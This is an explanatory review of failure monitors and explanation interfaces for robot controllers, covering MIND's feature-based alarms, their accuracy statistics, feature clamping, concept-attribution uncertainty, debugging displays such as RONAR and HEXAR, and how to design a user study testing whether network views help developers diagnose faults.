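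A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes the note from text alone, without images. The text lists the instruction, when each concept's features were active, what a successful rollout would have shown by then, the time of the alarm and the largest contributions. The prompt instructs the model not to mention any other concept.

In one OpenVLA rollout with the bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. According to the note, the policy "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting sign of a closed gripper. That decision supplied 30% of the evidence. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had stopped activating. MIND lists these features on a single line without a concept, so about a third of the evidence had no useful name.

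A developer who acts on such a note assumes that the attempt was failing, that the note matches the recorded features, and that it gives the true cause. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the others are right.

### Whether the alarm is correct

Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with one that reads the full activations and uses the same labels and thresholds. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful rollouts that caused a false alarm. The last column shows the best of several variants that they had specified before fitting any of them.

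| Controller and task | Full activations | Named features | Best preset variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) | Not reported |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) | Not reported |
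| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | Not reported |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) | 0.84 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) | 0.70 (13%) |

For π0.5 in simulation, 0.991 against 0.988 is a tie. The test's 77 failures and 88 successes make 6,776 pairs, and the two monitors put about 61 and 81 of these in the wrong order. Halving the false alarms is also a small difference, about three successful rollouts instead of five. The monitor lost nothing by reading only named features, which is the useful result. It also raised the alarm sooner, a median of 10 steps after the failure began compared with 25.

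Near-perfect scores in simulation deserve some suspicion because failed rollouts usually run to the time limit, while successful ones stop early. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that rollout length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.999 on a modified LIBERO suite. MIND's monitor does more than measure time. It doesn't receive the time as an input, and the named features raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 for a rule based only on length. Long failed rollouts still give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm, however. The LingBot-VLA scores avoid this problem because they cover only the opening frames, and they are much lower. In the pot task, though, most failures came after those frames, so no monitor could have done well.

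AUROC also doesn't reveal how many alarms are true. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate this with Bayes' rule:

P(failure | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

MIND's monitor for π0.5 detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful rollouts. Nearly half the test rollouts were failures, so 97% of its alarms would be true. If the robot failed only once in 20 attempts, 63% of its alarms would be true at the same rates.

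How well a failure detector works depends as much on its threshold as on its score. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a detector for π0.5 with an AUROC of 0.977. Lowering its threshold raised the share of failures it detected from 80% to 96%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%. Only 135 of the 2,772 test rollouts were failures, so more than half the alarms at the lower threshold would have been false.

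On the physical robot, the main monitors can't be distinguished from guessing, because all their confidence intervals include 0.5. For the stove task, the best preset variant caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm in eight successes. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of several variants after seeing the results inflates the figure. For the cups, the best variant caught 8 of 14 failures. It raised an alarm in all six attempts where the second cup went wrong, but in none of the four where the first one did.

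Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. When they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts as the robot data, the AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00. Developers who collect failures for such a monitor should therefore let them run for as long as is safe.

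### Whether the note matches the record

The language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placement and motion matched the recorded features 85 to 89% of the time on OpenVLA and 75% of the time on π0.5 in simulation. MIND checks each note against the record, and on OpenVLA it replaced 12 to 31% of the notes with fixed sentences. The program builds those sentences directly from the record, so using them every time would be safer, though less pleasant to read.

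The note's wording can also be stronger than the record supports. When a concept's features never come on, the note describes the concept as one the policy did not represent. On the physical robot, though, linear probes could read every concept from the activations, including those for which MIND had no named feature. It would be accurate to write "No feature named 'near bowl' was active", but not "The controller did not know that it was near the bowl".

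### Whether the controller acts through the features

Ahmed and colleagues tested decision features by clamping them, which means holding one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength throughout a simulated rollout. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and the arm was 5 to 22 cm from its normal path after 20 steps. Clamping other features or random directions raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

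These are strong results for labels such as "move up", although the clamp pushes the network outside its normal range. They don't cover the bowl example, because none of the 14 concepts concerns the gripper and MIND doesn't clamp state concepts such as "gripper near bowl".

On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x moved the arm the wrong way. The share of +x steps fell from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Another feature, only weakly linked to the opposite direction, −x, raised the share to 100%, and the robot no longer completed its task. Linear probes trained on the labels also pointed the wrong way, so the naming rule didn't cause the error. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the name still identifies the quantity through which the controller acts. The name does identify the axis, but it gives the wrong direction, so a developer who turned up "+x" to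 correct an arm drifting toward −x would make the drift worse.

The reversal may come from how π0.5 generates movement. In each round, the action expert corrects a half-finished action. If a feature tracks how far that action already points along +x, turning up the feature would make the network correct towards −x. Nobody has tested this explanation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related result in language models, where two states were distinct in the activations but adding a direction could not change one without the other.

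### Putting uncertainty on an explanation

BaTCAVe, a method from *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024), would probably reveal such a reversal without a rollout. It starts with example inputs that show a concept and others that don't. A linear boundary separates the network's activations for the two groups, and the direction across the boundary represents the concept. The score is the share of test inputs for which a small step in that direction would increase the action in question. For "+x" in π0.5, the score should be close to zero because the gradient points the other way.

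Many boundaries can separate the same examples, so BaTCAVe samples a range of them and reports how much the score varies. Sagar and colleagues recommend trusting an explanation only when the boundaries classify new examples accurately and the score varies little. If the boundaries are accurate but the score varies a lot, several explanations are possible.

The best example of BaTCAVe in use is a small wheeled robot whose network was trained to avoid an orange box. When the researchers described the training to 20 engineering students, many expected the network to have learned the colour orange. BaTCAVe indicated that the network had learned to tell dark objects from light ones, and changing the box's brightness changed the network's confidence. A saliency map would have highlighted the box whether the network was using colour or brightness.

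The uncertainty is less informative than it looks, because most of the published values can be roughly predicted from the score alone. Each sampled boundary gives a yes or no for each input, and any yes-or-no quantity with an average of s has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)). In one test with an arm lifting a cube, the gripper's opening scored 0.42 ± 0.49, and √(0.42 × 0.58) is also 0.49. A score near 0.5 can therefore look uncertain even if every boundary agrees, because the concept matters for half of the inputs.

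MIND's notes include no measure of uncertainty. The resampled monitors could provide one, for example the number of the 20 refits in which the main concept came first.

### Whether the note gives the true cause

The language model also assigns each failure a type. Ahmed and colleagues compared these types with the simulator's record or, on the real robot, with automatic labels. They did the same for a fixed rule that assigns types using the same features but no language model.

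| Controller and task | Right type, language model | Right type, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulated | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For OpenVLA, this makes 15 of 48 for the language model and 16 of 48 for the rule. The results are similar because the prompt included the rule's answer and the model kept it 41 times. On the Spatial suite, the monitor separated failures from successes almost perfectly, but only two of 19 notes named the right type of failure. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which lacks some of the stages that distinguish one type from another. On the stove task, the main confusion was between a lid the robot never grasped and a lid it didn't place, because features for holding the lid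 fired briefly in attempts where the hand never held it.

Even the correct failure type doesn't identify the cause. "Never grasped the bowl" fits both a gripper that closed too early and a misjudged position. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, has separate failure codes for a wrong spatial layout and for an action at the wrong time, and assigns them based on the first error from which the system could no longer recover. It also has a code for cases with too little evidence, which would make sense in MIND's notes too.

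A developer can test the cause in the bowl example by repeating the failed rollout without the suspected fault. They start from the same state with the same noise and hold the feature "gripper closing next" at zero until the gripper has reached the bowl in the simulator. If the robot now grasps the bowl, and suppressing an unrelated feature for the same length of time doesn't help, the early closure caused the failure. If the arm still stops short of the bowl with its gripper open, the controller probably misjudged the position and the note was wrong. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features to see where the arm would go, but not to repair a failed attempt.

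## Presenting explanations to the people who work with the robot

A written explanation of a failure, like MIND's notes, is only useful if someone reads it in time and can check it. A developer repairing the controller needs to see the activations the note is based on, while a bystander next to the arm mainly needs to know whether to step back. They need different displays, or at least different levels of detail in the same display.

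### Choices in an interface

Viewers can pause a replay, so it can show more than a live display, which they must read at a glance while the robot keeps moving. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes RONAR, a program that offers both. It uses a language model to write a running commentary on a household robot at three levels of detail. Alert mode reports only what needs the user's attention. Info mode describes what the robot sees, does and plans, without numbers or part names, and debug mode adds these.

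A summary can leave out the failure itself. RONAR selects key moments by adding up changes in the camera image and the joints until they pass a threshold, and it also marks each new step of the task. At the standard setting, it kept about 30 of the 1,018 frames in an average recording, but it kept a frame within 1.5 seconds of the failure for only 62% of failures. Marking only the steps kept 12 frames and lowered that share to 57%. Any summary should therefore link to the full recording.

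People who compare pictures with text tend to like the pictures. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), which concerns programs that write software, 18 of 20 participants volunteered that diagrams of the program's steps were extremely helpful or essential. In Sharma and Rawassizadeh's study, more than 70% of participants said visualisations made a network's training substantially more transparent to them. Neither figure shows that a picture helped anyone find a fault.

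RONAR's user study did measure this. Each of 24 people looked at four recorded failures of a robot carrying a cup to a sink and had to say when the robot failed and why. They used a different interface for each failure: video alone, video with plots of all the joint and base sensors, selected frames with the current step of the task, or those frames with the commentary. Adding the sensor plots to the video did not make their answers more accurate. The commentary saved a lot of time compared with video alone, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it also improved accuracy.

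Even a few dozen extra curves didn't help, which is a warning for anyone who wants to show a whole network. But most participants had little experience with this robot, and a developer who knows its joints might learn more from the plots. The robot also followed a programmed sequence of steps, and RONAR doesn't read activations, so the study tested explanations of the software around a network.

The designer also has to decide where to show the picture. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, compare the options in a survey of 175 papers. A monitor shows no depth and ties the user to a desk. A projector can draw on the table for everyone to see, but bright light washes out the picture and the robot's arm can block it. A see-through headset leaves the hands free, but covers only a narrow part of the view. Anything drawn over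 the real scene has to line up with it. Printed markers are a cheap way to do this, while motion-capture cameras are more precise but expensive and hard to move. A monitor is good enough for a heatmap of features, which gains nothing from being shown over the table. The point where the gripper is about to close is easier to understand when it is drawn on the table itself.

### Explaining the software around the network

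*A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface built at the Honda Research Institute Europe. It connects to a simulated home and to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "juice is something to drink". A developer types a question to the robot and can switch between three views. The first shows the robot's camera image, the second shows the facts and function calls behind its answer, and the third shows the graph's objects in their places on a 3D map.

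When one developer asked where there was something to eat, the robot's answer included a fork. He followed the path through the robot's knowledge graph, found a link between "fork" and "eat", and deleted it, after which the robot no longer listed the fork. He could make this repair because every link in a knowledge graph has a meaning that people can read. A weight in a neural network has no such label, so the same view of a network would not have shown him what to delete.

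Five robotics experts used the interface in their daily work for three weeks. They found several bugs, including one where the system duplicated a key after the robot moved it. They complained that the graph looked chaotic when it showed many nodes, and suggested merging the camera and graph views to reduce switching. Some errors arose when the program translated a question into function calls, a step the interface didn't show. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much faster the experts worked than they did with their old consoles.

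*ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) connects a language model to the log messages of a ROS robot. A sensor can fail without leaving a message in the log, so another program checks the camera and the laser scanner for missing or corrupt data. When either program finds an error, the user gets a notification and can ask about it. The answer depends on the user's experience. A beginner gets an explanation of what a node is, and an expert gets a compact list of the node's connections.

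In a test on a simulated wheeled robot, ROS Help Desk detected all seven planted faults: delayed, lost and corrupted data from each of the two sensors, and a crashed node. ROSA, the older assistant it extends, detected two when asked. The comparison favours ROS Help Desk because its monitor was designed to look for faults like these.

The reports named the affected topic 97% of the time but were much worse at finding the true cause, for which a second language model that graded their reasoning gave them only 18%. That score may be too pessimistic, because the cause was a program that the researchers had inserted to spoil the messages, which they consider unlike a real fault. Three people who use ROS daily rated the system 4 out of 5 on average. The system would not help with a VLA that sends a valid command to move to the wrong place, because neither the log nor the sensors would contain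 an error.

### Sending the question to the right explainer

A robot's software usually has several modules, and each may need a different kind of explanation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives a home-assistance robot five explainers, one each for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending a pizza. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read logs. The help-request explainer uses a causal model to work out what would have changed the outcome. When a user asks "Why didn't you bring it?", HEXAR finds the step that failed and sends the question to the explainer for that step's module. If nothing failed, a language model chooses the explainer based on the wording of the question.

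The test used 20 scenarios with three versions of the task and three questions each, or 180 explanations per method.

| Method | Named the true cause | Included something false | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One language model with all the information | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

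The last row is the most useful for interface design. The merged explanations contained the true cause almost as often as HEXAR's did, but they also contained false statements. When the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger, the merged explanation listed the charger as a cause, along with a planning mistake that had never happened. An interface that shows every available explanation leaves the user to work out which ones are relevant.

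The 93% is probably higher than a developer would get on a new robot. Love and colleagues induced the failures themselves, and the navigation explainer's prompt listed examples of possible failures. Three of the co-authors graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them, but no users took part.

HEXAR can show a developer which module to investigate, but with a VLA most of the processing happens in a single module. HEXAR accepts explainers of any type, so it could pass the question to one that reads activations. None of the five explainers tested reads them.

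### A screen behind a talking robot

*A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) displays some of a neural network's internal numbers. The robot, a humanoid iCub, takes part in conversations with several people, and the network estimates from the speaker's face and posture whether the speaker is addressing the robot or someone to the left or right.

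A 50-inch screen behind the robot shows five windows. Three show the software around the network: the people the robot remembers, the camera image with detected faces, and a diagram of the active modules. The other two show values from the network. One is an attention map of the speaker's face. The other shows the face and the posture side by side, each sized by the weight the network gives it.

Viewers can't learn much from that last window. The two weights averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the two pictures stay almost the same size whatever the speaker does. The weights varied more in versions of the network that represented the face and posture with fewer numbers. A designer should check how much a value varies in ordinary recordings before giving it space on the screen.

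The robot can also say which part of an utterance most influenced its estimate, but this explanation has a similar problem. In sequences of ten frames, each frame's score was close to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.0055. The sentences matched what people expected only when the program required a score at least 0.02 above average. With a lower threshold, the robot sometimes gave explanations based on noise.

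Sixty people with no special knowledge of the system watched a video of the robot and rated its explanations from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Screen | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Facial expression | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Viewers were clearly less satisfied with the facial expressions than with speech or the screen, and the differences between speech and the screen were too small to be reliable. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what bystanders will tolerate, but not to whether the screen helps people find faults, because the viewers never had to explain a mistake.

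### Drawing what the robot can see

People often assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. The camera on Pepper, a humanoid robot, covers only 54.4° from left to right, while human vision covers over 180°. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) used a see-through headset to show this limit in four ways. While assembling a toy aeroplane, 41 people had to judge whether Pepper could see the part or tool they needed.

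| Display | Correct | Confidence (1 to 7) | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 | 11.4 s |

The blocks on the table did best, but the percentages correspond to 19 of 20 people for the blocks and 17 of 21 for the panels, a difference of only a few people. Each participant saw only one of these two displays, and saw it last, after some practice with the task.

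The confidence column matters more for anyone designing an explanation. People without a display were wrong a third of the time but felt about as sure as those who were almost always right. People who saw the panels had the highest average confidence, although the difference was not conclusive. Some of those who got it wrong had mistaken the transparent panels for beams of light and thought the robot could see whatever was inside them, which is the opposite of what the panels meant.

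This display shows the camera's geometry but nothing about the network. An object inside the field of view may have no effect on the robot's commands. The same headset could draw the controller's planned hand positions on the table, which would at least show the network's output.

### One timeline for the whole robot

The following proposed layout is untested. It puts four rows on a shared time axis, with one cursor across all of them.

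| Row | Content |
|---|---|
| Camera | The pictures the network received, with the planned path of the hand drawn on top |
| Commands | Target and measured positions, with a mark wherever a new chunk of actions begins |
| Network | For a small controller, the live drawing from NeuroVis. For a VLA, a heatmap of about 20 named features and the five unnamed ones that changed most |
| Events | Alarms, lost messages, changes of instruction and written notes |

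Every row shows the number of each model run. When the developer clicks on a command, the camera row jumps to the picture that led to it. Clicking on a note highlights the features it mentions. The display also includes the unnamed features, in case the fault lies in one of them.

While the robot is moving, the screen shows only the camera row and the alarms. A bystander sees one sentence, such as "Stopped: the gripper missed the mug." The developer opens the other rows afterwards.

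### Diagnosing a missed grasp

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and closes its gripper on air. Like π0, its controller executes 25 actions in half a second before it uses a new picture. An alarm appears at 12.3 s, and the developer clicks on it.

The command row shows that the hand came within 2 mm of its target and that the gripper closed on command at 12.1 s. The servos carried out the network's commands, so the target was wrong. In the camera picture from 12.1 s, the mug is three centimetres to the left of the gripper. Someone with only a video would probably conclude that the network's estimate of the mug's position was wrong.

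The run number leads to a different explanation. The commands came from run 24, which used a picture taken at 11.60 s, and in that picture the mug is exactly where the gripper later closed. The video shows someone bumping the table at 11.75 s. In the network row, the features for approaching and grasping look the same during run 24 as in successful attempts. In run 25, which used a picture from 12.10 s, the feature "gripper near mug" switches off and the planned path bends to the left. The network responded to the mug's new position as soon as it received a picture of it, but by then the gripper was already closing.

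The likely cause is the half-second without a new picture. To test this, the developer sets the robot to execute only 10 actions before running the model again. The next picture would then arrive at 11.80 s and the corrected commands at 11.88 s, about a fifth of a second before the grasp. The developer runs several attempts with each setting, bumps the table at the same point in each attempt, and compares the success rates.

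The same rows would point elsewhere if they showed something different:

| What the rows show | Where to look | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The hand doesn't reach its target | Servos or gains | Send the same targets without running the network |
| The picture is current, but the target is wrong | Network | Move the mug, then hold the suspected feature at zero |
| The picture is much older than usual | Camera or communication | Measure the delay with the robot standing still |

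### Testing whether a display helps

A worked example like this one makes any layout look good, because its author already knows the answer. No one seems to have published a controlled study in which robot developers diagnose faults using a display of a whole neural network. Grant and colleagues present Action Atlas, one of the largest browsers of a robot controller's internals, as an aid to auditing, but they still advise developers to test a model under changed conditions before deploying it.

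*AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a different kind of software, offers a model for such a trial. It describes a debugger for programs in which a language model writes and repairs code. Six people used the debugger and six used ordinary logs, with 12 minutes to find each of two bugs. The researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew the programs. The remaining five found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the group using logs. On separate questions about what a program had done, the groups' median scores were almost the same, 67% and 64%. A display can evidently help people find a bug without much improving their general understanding, so a trial should measure diagnosis directly.

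The paper calls the difference on each bug statistically significant, but too few people took part to support this. The result for each bug was 3 of 5 people against 1 of 6. If the debugger made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about one time in five.

The researchers would plant faults with known causes in a robot. A small program between two ROS nodes can delay or corrupt messages, as in the ROS Help Desk test. Other faults should be inside the network, such as a disabled group of neurons or a feature held at the wrong strength, since a network display should reveal these. Some recordings should contain no fault, to show how often people report one anyway.

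Both groups would get the video, the logs and the curves of commands and joint positions. Only one would also get the network view, so that any difference between the groups comes from that view. A third group could get a network view from an unrelated recording. If that group does as well as the one with the real view, the activations aren't helping.

RONAR's study has two features worth copying. Each participant got a different one of the 24 possible pairings of four failures with four interfaces, and all 24 were used, so an easy failure couldn't favour one interface. Participants also learned the correct time of the failure before they were asked for its cause, so the study tested finding the moment of failure separately from explaining it.

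The graders should write down the correct diagnosis beforehand and score the answers without knowing which display each person used. They should record the full time limit for each unsuccessful attempt, because otherwise a display that makes people give up on the hard faults could look fast. Participants should also state how sure they are. In the following invented results, each group makes 100 diagnoses.

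| | Ordinary tools | With the network view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong and unsure | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong and confident | 20 | 24 |

Developers make 20 more correct diagnoses with the network view, but also four more confident mistakes. If the robot works near people, those four mistakes could matter more, because a developer who is confidently wrong may return the robot to service without fixing the fault.

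The number of participants depends on the size of the improvement the trial has to detect. For a rise from p1 to p2 in the share of correct diagnoses, the usual approximation for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that does. For a rise from 50% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 people per group. With 12 people per group, the display would have to raise the share from 50% to about 95%.

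Few laboratories can recruit 182 robot developers, but each person can diagnose several faults. Six diagnoses by one person provide less information than six by different people, because someone who diagnoses one fault correctly is more likely to diagnose the others correctly. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the trial needs 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as many diagnoses. That is 182 diagnoses per group, or 31 people making six each. Each participant should use only one of the displays, because someone who has seen a type of fault in the network view may later recognise it without that view.
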